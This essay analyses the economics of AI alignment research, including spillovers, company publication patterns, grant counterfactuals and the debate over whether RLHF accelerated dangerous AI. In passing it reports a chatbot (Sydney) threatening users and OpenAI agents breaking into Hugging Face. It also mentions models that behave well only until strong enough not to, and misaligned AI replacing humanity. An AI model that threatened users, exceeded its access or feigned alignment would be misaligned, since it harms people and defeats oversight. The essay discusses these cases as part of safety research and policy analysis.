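Alignment methods such as RLHF have mostly resembled the first case, since rivals could adopt them freely. Patents offer limited protection, because it is hard to say where one idea ends and the next begins, and employees take what they know to their next job. The problem is worst for basic research, which is useful mainly for further research. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, which leads another inventor to test related metals. The second inventor is using the discovery and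 should in principle pay for it, but no patent office could track such debts. DPO built on RLHF in the same way, starting from its objective but dropping the separate reward model.

None of this proves that companies will neglect a particular project. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create, but 2.2% of $10 billion is $220 million, more than enough to pay for a $50 million project. InstructGPT cost so little compared with GPT-3 that OpenAI didn't have to keep much of its value to profit. Limited appropriability stops projects that cost more than the company would keep but less than everyone would gain. This happens more often to slow, expensive methods than to cheap ones with quick returns.

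### Racing for the same customers

Companies can also do too much research. A company that improves its chatbot may win customers who were nearly as happy with a rival's, in which case its profit comes largely at the rival's expense. Economists call this business stealing. The table compares two hypothetical projects that each cost $100 million, with all figures in millions of dollars.

| | Slightly better chatbot | Method that rivals copy |
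|---|---|---|
| Company's extra profit, before the cost | 150 | 80 |
| Change in rivals' profits | −130 | +30 |
| Gain to users | 30 | 100 |
| Net result for the company | +50 | −20 |
| Net result for everyone | −50 | +110 |

The company will choose the project that makes the world poorer and turn down the one that makes it richer. Whether companies do too much research or too little overall depends on which kind of project is more common.

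Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured knowledge spillovers and business stealing separately by identifying which American companies used similar technology and which sold similar products. This was possible because two companies can be close in one respect and far apart in the other. Knowledge spillovers were larger than business stealing, and research returned at least twice as much to society as to the company that did it.

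An update, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, covers 1,985 companies and extends the data to 2015. To measure how close two companies are in technology, it takes the share of each company's patents in each of 426 classes and calculates

closeness = Σ(aₖbₖ) / √(Σaₖ² × Σbₖ²)

where aₖ and bₖ are the two companies' shares in class k. Companies with identical shares score 1, and companies with no class in common score 0. If one has half its patents in speech recognition and half in computer vision, and the other has half in speech recognition and half in robotics, they score 0.5. The same formula applied to sales in each industry measures how directly two companies compete. The researchers then added up the research of every other company, weighted by closeness, and looked at what happened to a company when that total grew.

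An extra dollar of research brought society a return of 57.7%, compared with 13.6% for the company that spent it. The ratio of society's return to the company's had risen from about three in the mid-1980s to about four. There was also business stealing, as research by direct competitors lowered a company's market value and the number of patents it produced. Companies also showed signs of racing each other. When competitors' research grew by 10%, a company's own research grew by about 5.4% relative to its sales.

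The gap between the two returns is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal. One check used changes in tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects. In that check, the apparent benefit of other companies' research to a company's market value fell by two-thirds, but the benefit to its productivity held up.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the problem of tracing spillovers by looking at the whole economy, where one company's gain at another's expense cancels out and failed projects count as costs. If a year of research costs a share s of national income and makes the country permanently richer by a fraction g, then at a discount rate of r

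benefit per dollar = (g/r) / s

The United States spends about 2.7% of its income on research, and its income per person grows by 1.8% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, each dollar of research returns (0.018/0.05)/0.027, or about $13. New ideas often need new equipment, and adding that investment (4% of income) to the cost lowers the return to about $5, which Jones and Summers consider conservative. These figures are averages over all research, and the next dollar may return less. Jones and Summers still expect its return to be high, partly because nobody can tell in advance which research will succeed.

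Even a return of $5 isn't a reason to choose alignment research over other research. If all innovation pays that well, it makes more sense to support innovation in general, for instance with a tax credit. Product spillovers justify choosing alignment research only if they are larger or more neglected than the spillovers from whatever else the money could fund.

### Which effect fits AI in 2026

These estimates come from the whole economy or from companies before modern chatbots existed, so they may not apply to AI developers. The AI market does look like a race, since several companies sell similar products, users can switch in minutes, and people who use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value them about equally. A small lead on a popular test can bring in customers that a rival then spends heavily to win back.

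Knowledge also spreads fast, though perhaps less freely than it did in 2022. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. Secrecy gives a company more reason to pay for research, but rivals then have to repeat the work, and their users have to wait for the benefits. NVIDIA, however, publishes detailed recipes, probably in part because it sells chips to the companies that use them.

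Companies most likely spend plenty, and perhaps too much, on improvements that win customers directly. They probably spend too little on improvements that rivals can copy easily or that buyers can't see, such as a drop in errors that would have gone unnoticed. So companies may fund enough product-improving research in total but too little of the kinds that help users most. This judgment rests on general economics, because AI developers don't publish enough about their spending and profits for anyone to repeat the study by Lucking and colleagues on them.

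### What companies have chosen to study

Published papers give a rough idea of where companies put their effort. Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 company papers in their review into 11 areas and considered whether research in each would make a company's products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback, including RLHF | 31 (39%) | Large for methods that are ready to use |
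| Mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's inner workings) | 19 (24%) | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Allows uses where more is at stake |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 (11%) | May yield ideas for improving models |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 (4%) | Could make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Large |
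| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods of building AI) | 2 (3%) | Unlikely soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Little |
| Model organisms of misalignment (building faulty models on purpose to study the fault) | 1 (1%) | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Growing as agents spread |
| Controlling untrusted AI (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little |

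Of the 80 papers, 44 (55%) are on human feedback, robustness or honesty, the areas with the clearest benefits for customers. This fits the view that companies study what is profitable.

Besides usefulness, Delaney and colleagues consider reputation and regulation as incentives. All three often encourage or discourage the same research. A company that trains a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public, and if a product later causes harm, proof that the company knew of the danger could count against it in court. When agents from several developers cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single developer has much to gain from preventing it. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected without outside support.

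Profit doesn't explain everything in the table. Interpretability helps products only indirectly but still came second, mainly because of Anthropic, whose history and values may matter more here than its commercial interests. Anthropic researchers also pioneered work on model organisms, contrary to what commercial incentives would suggest. Honesty would be extremely valuable to companies, yet they published only three papers on it. Delaney and colleagues put each paper in a single area, so some work on truthfulness was probably counted under human feedback. Companies may also keep their best methods for reducing false answers to themselves, and may withhold work on robustness to avoid helping attackers. The search also missed some relevant work, including DeepMind research on how agents cooperate.

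In a larger count that covers universities as well as companies, Strauss and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. After dividing credit among co-authors, they found that these papers made up 16% of companies' output and 12% of universities'. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for particular risks. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, so a ratio well below that for a given risk suggests that the companies are especially interested in it.

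| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and similar behavior | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies did relatively more work on errors that annoy their customers and relatively less on harm to third parties. None of the papers on behavior dealt with addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. The numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words, but one would expect this pattern from companies that sell to the people who notice the errors.

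Neither count shows that companies do enough research in any area. Thirty-one papers on human feedback may still be too few if each benefits society by several times its cost. The counts are better evidence of where an extra grant would face the least competition.

### A profitable gain is still a gain

If the market already funds enough research of some kind, philanthropists have no reason to pay for more of it, but the research may still have done good. A vaccine saves just as many lives when its manufacturer profits from it as when a charity pays for it, and a tally of what vaccines have achieved should include both. An assessment of alignment research should likewise include the benefits of RLHF to users, whoever paid for it, minus the benefits they would have had without the research. OpenAI's own spending on InstructGPT, for example, was spending on alignment research.

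The four-step argument is therefore about grants, and there it has an awkward consequence for the people most likely to use it. If a company would have done a project anyway, a grant for that project adds no product gain, but it adds no reduction in risk either. Let P be what the project is worth to users and R what its reduction in risk is worth. If a is the chance that users would have got the product gain anyway, and b the chance that the reduction in risk would have happened anyway, then

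value added by the grant = (1 − a)P + (1 − b)R

Leaving P out of the sum because companies would have supplied it, while still counting all of R, assumes that a is 100% and b is 0%. For a single method that produces both P and R, a and b may be nearly equal. If both are 90%, the grant adds 10% of P and 10% of R, and the ratio between them is the same as if no company had been interested.

For some projects, a is much higher than b. A company might tune its chatbot to please today's customers without ever testing whether the same method would work on a system whose human supervisors can't follow what it does. A grant for that test would add to safety, but users would have had the better chatbot without it. The argument works for projects like this one, but it has to be made separately for each project.

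### How the tally differs for each funder

Funders also differ in which benefits they count. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $40 million to users, half of them in the company's home country. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth $5 million to the world, including $1 million to that country. The table shows the value that a grant covering the full cost would add, depending on how much the company could earn from the project.

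| Who decides, and what they count | Company would earn $12 million | Company would earn $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company: its own profit | Does the project without a grant | Doesn't do it without a grant |
| Philanthropist: existential risk only | $0 | $5 million |
| Philanthropist: existential risk and users' welfare | $0 | $45 million |
| Government: its own citizens and companies | $0 | $27 million |

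In the first column, a grant is a gift to shareholders. In the second, the product gains give a philanthropist who counts users' welfare good reason to pay, since the other $5 million in benefits wouldn't justify a $10 million grant. The government also has good reason to pay. It leaves out foreign users but counts the company's $6 million in earnings. If the company took those earnings from another domestic company, the government should leave them out too.

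If the grant can be smaller, the product gains help even the philanthropist who cares only about existential risk, because they lower the cost of funding safety. The company is only $4 million short of breaking even, so a grant of slightly more than that would get the project done and buy $5 million worth of risk reduction.

The size of the shortfall is hard to measure. A company that expects a grant has an incentive to say it can't afford the work, and the funder can't see its accounts. A government can avoid some of this problem by offering a tax credit to all companies, but the credit also rewards research they would have done without it. A government can also require safety work by law, which a philanthropist can't do. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not driven by profit would have to finance some research, and he admitted that it would be hard to decide how much to spend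 and to make sure researchers spent it well.

### Which research outside funders should back

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, offer advice to governments, foundations and international bodies that want to support alignment in the public interest. They recommend the work that reduces large-scale risks from accidents and misuse the most for each unit of added usefulness. They give several reasons to think companies neglect such work:

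- Competition pushes each developer to spend on staying ahead.
- Developers can see at once when a model becomes more useful, but not when a catastrophe becomes less likely.
- A developer may keep much of the value its models create while bearing only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.

Money spent on neglected work is less likely to replace money a company would have spent anyway, and more likely to go toward problems that are still easy to solve. Their examples of neglected work include models that avoid gaining more power than they need, methods for detecting when a model behaves in a novel way, and model organisms. They also include honesty, but note that some honesty work, such as getting everyday questions right, is very useful to customers.

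Taken literally, the ratio is a poor guide, because a project's usefulness to users is only a clue to whether the work would happen without a grant. Suppose two projects cost the same. The first reduces risk by an amount worth $5 million and gives users $40 million, while the second reduces risk by $1 million and gives users nothing. The ratio favours the second project, which is the right choice if companies are certain to do the first. But if there is an even chance that they won't, a grant for the first project adds $2.5 million in expected risk reduction, more than the second project's $1 million, even before counting the benefit to users.

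Guest and colleagues allow for much of this. They don't tell funders to avoid useful research, and they expect a funder with a lot of money to run out of projects with a very high ratio and move on to others. They also warn that experts disagree about which projects have a high ratio, and recommend that funders consult outside specialists. They accept that more useful AI is often good for society, but their advice gives product gains no positive weight in choosing between projects. Delaney and colleagues are more open on this point, listing additional benefits among the things a funder should consider, but they leave them out of their own analysis.

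### When profit helps a safety method spread

Other people who want to reduce AI risk think funders should look for commercial value instead of avoiding it. They use the term "alignment windfall", the opposite of an alignment tax, for work that a company expects will both help align much more powerful AI and raise its own profits within about a year. RLHF is the standard example. Another is a research assistant that breaks a question into small steps its users can check, because customers who pay for accuracy are also paying for a system that people can supervise.

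The case for windfalls starts from the observation that a safety method does nothing until developers use it. Companies under pressure will cut whatever slows them down, and a future competitor may care less about safety than today's leaders. All of them will adopt a method that makes money, but only if they know about it, and young companies especially tend to plan only a few months ahead. Outsiders can therefore help by finding and publicising profitable safety methods, or by using regulation and public pressure to change what is profitable.

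Commercial value can reduce risk by leading more developers to adopt a method, and this benefit is separate from the welfare of users. Suppose a method would reduce risk by an amount worth $100 million if every major developer used it, and proportionally less if only some did. Suppose also that 30% of them would adopt it if it cost them money to use, but 90% would if it improved their products. Commercial value would then raise the reduction in risk from $30 million to $90 million. The extra $60 million would remain even if the better products did nothing for users' welfare, as could happen if people bought them only to keep up with everyone else. If users also gained $40 million, the total would be $130 million. An estimate of risk reduction based on 90% adoption already includes the effect of commercial appeal, so adding a further sum for it would count it twice.

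Ease of copying discourages any one company from paying to discover a method, but it helps the method spread to every company once someone has discovered it. A method that is expensive to find, cheap to copy and profitable to use is therefore a poor investment for the first developer, even though all the others benefit from it. Outside funders should be especially interested in such methods, but both the four-step argument and a simple rule against useful research imply that they should look elsewhere.

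Critics of the windfall idea doubt that many such methods exist. A company that wants higher profits can usually do better by making its model cheaper or more capable than by studying whether it might deceive its developers. Defenders reply that the largest future market is for agents that do office work, and that a business won't hand its accounts to an agent it can't trust. Both may be right, since customers can check whether an agent pays the correct invoices but can't check how it would behave if it were much more powerful. Companies may therefore adopt only the part of a method that customers can test.

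Partial safety can do harm. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but too dangerous for the release to be good for society. Suppose a release would earn the developer $0.5 billion and benefit society as a whole by $3 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion, everything it has, and cost society $1 trillion.

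| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Does it release? | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | No | $0 |
| 0.5% | $0.25 billion | Yes | −$2 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.05 billion | Yes | +$2 billion |

Research that cuts the chance from 2% to 0.5% removes three-quarters of the danger and creates a product that people want, but it leaves society $2 billion worse off because the developer would otherwise have kept the system off the market. A further cut to 0.1% would make the release worthwhile for society, but the developer is already selling the product and has only $0.2 billion in expected losses left to avoid. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing as one remedy, which would let a regulator block a release that carries more risk than society will accept.

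## Whether companies would have done it anyway, and what its early arrival cost

A safety method that makes AI worth selling also attracts money to AI, and some of that money funds more powerful systems. If those systems are dangerous, better products contribute to harm that consumer surplus doesn't measure. People have argued about this most over RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his years of work on the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, disputed the defence in the comments.

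### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He thought the simplest plausible plans for alignment all depended on it. He also expected those plans to run into harder problems later, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well only until it is strong enough not to. Few researchers would study the flaws of a method that nobody had got to work, so he set out to make the basic version work first. It could then support more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer.

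He answered the objection that this made AI more profitable by saying that RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' revenue, and that imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good dialogues, worked nearly as well. He said RLHF would matter more over time, but that somebody else would certainly have developed it by then. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Both cover only his own contribution, and many others worked on RLHF.

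Christiano also thought holding RLHF back would have been unwise. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. Holding RLHF back would also have created an overhang, a store of unused potential that people can exploit all at once. If chatbots had stayed clumsy, investors would have underestimated the models behind them for longer, then invested heavily when they discovered what the models could do.

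### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Habryka found it hard to reconcile this with ChatGPT's success, most of which he credited to RLHF. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things. RLHF gave companies fine control over what a model would say, which in his view removed an obstacle to selling language models.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. ChatGPT was easy to use and built for conversation, whereas OpenAI had offered its earlier models mainly to software developers, so the public saw two years of progress at once. He thought a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

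Two of OpenAI's models come close to testing this. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate examples, including model outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had been unimpressed by the older model in small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. The two models may also have learned from different pretraining data, which could explain some of the difference. Because human ratings helped select the older model's examples, the comparison tests the value of reinforcement learning more than that of human preferences.

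The other disputed evidence is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and that became notorious for threatening users. Habryka saw it as what a company gets from the next best method after RLHF, and called it economically unviable. But the claim that Microsoft had skipped RLHF was a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Someone else in the thread pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, which older models trained without RLHF didn't do, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. Sydney also read web pages, and some users planted text online to provoke it.

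Branwen pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. This supports Habryka's argument more than the example of Sydney does. Two models could differ only modestly on typical requests, as Christiano believed, even if only one was fit for a large company to release.

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, reopened the dispute in August 2026 with *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He cites the InstructGPT result in which raters preferred a small model to one more than 100 times larger. He reads this as a victory over a GPT-3 that had learned from demonstrations, but the larger model was the original GPT-3, so the result can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of imitation. He would have better support from the 73% of comparisons in which raters preferred InstructGPT to a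 model of the same size trained only on demonstrations. That is a clear win for RLHF, but a win rate doesn't show how much better the answers were. Imitation would probably have given OpenAI a popular chatbot, though one that needed more work before it was safe to release.

### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mainly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first called this totally unreasonable. If one credits ChatGPT with that much, and credits GPT-3, Google's decisions and better chips in the same way, the amounts soon add up to far more than the whole change in investment.

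Habryka then explained that he put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion and thought it could easily vary by half from year to year. About half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, would depend on how well products did, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that amount. Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. An extra $10 billion would increase Habryka's total by 2–5%, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree.

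They still disagreed about how much time that money bought.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner ChatGPT brought powerful AI | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small, since imitation would have had a similar effect | At least half |

Habryka's range is higher because he thought the new money would go more directly towards powerful AI than most investment does, and because he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. When he read that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half. He also worried about the number of competitors, since regulation is harder when large companies like Microsoft and Google have committed to AI. A third commenter thought those companies might welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden advances could make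 the public more willing to regulate.

All of these figures are guesses. We can't check them against the investment boom since then, because nobody knows how much of it would have happened without ChatGPT. Applying Habryka's "at least half" to his own range makes RLHF responsible for at least 4–8 weeks. The few days in Christiano's footnote are an estimate for his own work only, so they aren't comparable with the table's figures, which are for a product that many people built.

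### A dilemma, and what timing does to it

Another commenter replied to Christiano's defence that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who developed it added nothing, and if not, they sped up dangerous AI. Habryka's related complaint was that people had, as he remembered it, defended their work on RLHF by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them, which makes it awkward to say later that its side effects were inevitable.

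Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters even if it was bound to happen. Otherwise most of science would count for nothing, since somebody usually makes each discovery eventually. Early work on RLHF let researchers start sooner on the next problem. It also steered companies towards a clean method with a reward they could adjust, instead of a collection of improvised fixes. Any acceleration it caused is a downside to weigh against the benefits, as with most worthwhile things.

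This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Suppose RLHF arrived T years early, each year of early arrival was worth b to users, and each year did h of harm by speeding up dangerous AI. Then

net effect on users and risk = T × (b − h)

If RLHF arrived a year early, users had better chatbots for an extra year and investors had an extra year of enthusiasm. If it arrived a week early, both effects are about 50 times smaller. The length of the head start, T, affects the size of the net effect but not whether it is positive. Showing that RLHF was nearly inevitable therefore shrinks the benefit to users as well as the harm. In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader called it a kind of accounting fraud to count the good effects of one's work as one's own and treat the bad ones as inevitable.

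The benefit to safety depends on how much time researchers have to find out what RLHF fails to fix, after it arrives and before dangerous AI does. If both arrive 13 weeks early, researchers gain no time. If RLHF arrives 13 weeks early and brings dangerous AI only four days closer, they gain more than 12 weeks. If it brings dangerous AI four to eight weeks closer, as Habryka's figures imply, they gain five to nine weeks.

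Extra weeks help only if researchers can use them, and Christiano conceded this was a problem. Most of the methods that were supposed to follow RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected them to show promise on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. Ngo is harsher, saying that to a first approximation the step after RLHF never came.

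### Who the others were

Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF, and his main example was the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT. He thought its leader, John Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because Schulman had safety motives of his own. Anthropic also had RLHF early, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka wanted to see a group adopt the method with no connection to its pioneers.

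Ngo's history suggests that such groups were scarce. Geoffrey Irving had worked on RLHF at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, where he led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with it. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later admitted he had thought it wouldn't work. Much of ChatGPT's code came from WebGPT, a model that could search the web. Several researchers had joined the WebGPT project because they hoped searching would make models more honest. Researchers at all three companies could tell themselves that someone else would do the work if they didn't, but that person was often another alignment researcher using the same excuse.

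Suppose three such groups are each about to develop RLHF, and nobody else would manage it for two years. If one group dropped out, the other two would finish just as soon, so no single group brings RLHF forward, although together they bring it forward by two years. A philanthropist deciding whether to fund one of the groups should therefore expect the grant to produce no product gain and no acceleration. But anyone assessing the effect of alignment research as a whole on users should count two years of better products and of whatever harm came with them.

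The two-year figure is made up. A much longer delay is hard to believe, because companies were already fine-tuning models on human data, and larger models would have made the commercial reward for a pleasant chatbot obvious. But the history weakens the claim that commercial developers were just about to do the same thing.

### A quarter of a year of better chatbots

A rough calculation puts the gain to users on the same scale as the risk. The share and the timing below are purely illustrative.

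benefit = annual surplus × share due to the technique × years brought forward

The July 2026 survey estimated the benefit to American users at $183 billion a year. If a technique accounts for 5% of that and alignment research brought the technique forward by three months, the benefit from its earlier arrival is $183 billion × 0.05 × 0.25, or about $2.3 billion.

If a three-month delay to the technique had pushed back the market's whole growth, users today would be where they were three months ago, and they would have missed roughly the latest three months of surplus in total. This is the reason for using the surplus for 2026, even though the technique arrived years earlier, when few people had a chatbot. If the market had caught up after a slow start, users would have missed less.

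On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a global catastrophe is worth $646 billion, or $646 million for each chance in a million. Raising the risk by about 3.5 in a million over the decade would therefore cancel the whole benefit to users. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Benefit to users | Rise in risk that cancels it |
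|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3 billion | 3.5 in a million |
| Surplus of $90 billion a year | $1.1 billion | 1.7 in a million |
| Surplus of $280 billion a year | $3.5 billion | 5.4 in a million |
| Technique accounts for 1% | $0.5 billion | 0.7 in a million |
| Technique accounts for 20% | $9.2 billion | 14 in a million |
| One week early | $0.2 billion | 0.3 in a million |
| Two years early | $18.3 billion | 28 in a million |
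| Shulman and Thornley's higher value per life and lower discount rate | $2.3 billion | 1.4 in a million |

The two surplus figures come from cutting off the earlier survey's valuations at $200 and $1,000 a month instead of $500. The estimates in the two-year row are too high, because the surplus was only $116 billion a year in July 2025. Uncertainty about the timing matters most, since two years is about 100 times as long as one week.

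Nobody can measure a change in risk of a few in a million, but we can estimate how much acceleration would produce one. Suppose that each year sooner that powerful AI arrives raises the chance of catastrophe in that decade by one percentage point. This rate is invented too, though someone who shares Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI could easily accept it. One day of acceleration then adds 27 in a million to the risk, and about three hours would cancel the $2.3 billion. Three days, in the range of Christiano's guess about his own work, would cost $53 billion.

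The safety benefit could be just as large. If early work on RLHF lowered the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, that was worth about $65 billion. In either case, better chatbots make little difference to the total, and the case for the research depends on whether it reduced risk by more than its early arrival increased it. Product gains would matter more to someone who thinks both effects were close to zero.

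### Whether speed is a cost at all

The calculation includes the danger of faster AI but not its possible benefits to people. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks this omission is enormous. He expects powerful AI to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people now alive, and he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of today's choices over billions of years. If he is right, bringing powerful AI closer is another benefit of RLHF besides better products.

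He does accept some delay for safety. He would wait a year if that lowered the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he wouldn't wait a decade to lower it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that time. A billion deaths in a decade is 100 million a year, or 1.25% of the eight billion people alive, so by these figures a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.25 points. His estimate of deaths looks high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI prevented every death from its first day, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.75 points to break even.

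The invented rate of one point a year falls between the two. Someone who accepts that rate and shares Barnett's hopes for medicine should consider a small acceleration roughly neutral, but someone who expects medical progress to depend more on clinical trials and factories than on AI should still consider it harmful overall.

Barnett thinks that delay would hardly lower the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he believes language models are improving in the same way. On this view, RLHF made AI safer partly by getting it into use. The commenter titotal agreed that society learns by using a technology, but pointed out that society has less time to adapt when the technology changes faster. The comparison with aeroplanes also holds only if enough people survive an accident to learn from it. When OpenAI's agents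 broke into Hugging Face six months after the essay appeared, OpenAI could study what had happened and change its training, which it couldn't do after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity.

People who give great weight to future generations usually reject Barnett's trade, since a decade of delay is trivial next to losing the entire future. He replies that an AI civilisation would survive the humans it replaced, so the future wouldn't be empty. This answers the objection only if such a civilisation would be worth having. One commenter expected a misaligned AI to make much worse use of the future than people would, by the commenter's own values, and thought the result could be terrible.

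Another commenter suggested speeding up specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett doubts this would achieve much. He expects general-purpose agents to do far more for health and prosperity, because new treatments depend on whole industries, and he thinks the same abilities make these agents both useful and dangerous. If he is right, funders can't expect the largest product gains without some acceleration.

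### Commercially useful safety work in 2026

Ngo criticizes people who meant to advance safety ahead of capabilities (what AI systems can do) for advancing both and using weak arguments to avoid noticing. He doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He singles out the overhang argument, which treats speeding up one ingredient of AI progress as harmless on the assumption that another ingredient will limit progress later. But safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, which left very little to limit it. Some of them now also expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without more hardware. If they're right, the early progress brought the danger closer.

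Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output is hard to check, agreed in the comments that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. He was less troubled by the acceleration. He argued that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so progress on alignment will almost inevitably make the products easier to sell. In his view, this doesn't show that the work did more harm than good. He wanted Ngo to examine the benefits as carefully as the costs. For example, current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they still reason in text that people can read.

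Raemon, another commenter, starts from the opposite presumption. Raemon argues that companies will fix a fault once it is obvious enough to hurt them, and that fixing it earlier doesn't leave more time afterwards if dangerous AI also comes earlier. On this view, safety researchers should spend the early years on problems that no customer has noticed. Without a specific argument to the contrary, Raemon expects commercially useful safety work to be "probably worse than useless". Someone replied that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough for the whole world to stop and wait for a solution. In that case, early work could still determine whether a solution exists in time.

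Interpretability research raises the same problem less obviously. Critics warn that engineers who understand a model's inner workings can also see where it is inefficient and build a more powerful one. This has happened at least once, on a small scale, when tests from interpretability research guided the design of Hyena, which replaces a component found in most language models and needs less computation. Nobody has estimated how much such work has sped up AI, but so far it has improved products far less than RLHF did.

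Ngo is much less critical of interpretability than of RLHF, and praises Anthropic's early interpretability work as valuable science. Marks answered that many people in the field think it is full of shoddy work and illusory progress. He considers practical applications a good way to find out which insights are real. If so, product gains are also evidence about the research, because fixing a fault in a working product shows that a method is more than plausible in theory. Ngo thinks researchers learn far more by asking why a method works than by asking whether it does.

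He expects the same dispute over two newer kinds of work. One is training AI on tasks whose results people can't easily check. Companies need this for their next products as much as safety researchers need it for supervision. The other is building AI systems that do alignment research. A system that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too.

Researchers who hold back useful ideas get little reward for it. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models space to write out their thinking, and building software around them so that they could act as agents. Both ideas later became central to AI products. The group saw that they would make AI more capable and published nothing about them. It received almost no credit for this and struggled for the next few years to keep staff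 and raise money. A funder who rewards product gains without subtracting the harm from speeding up AI development would make it even harder for researchers to hold back such ideas.
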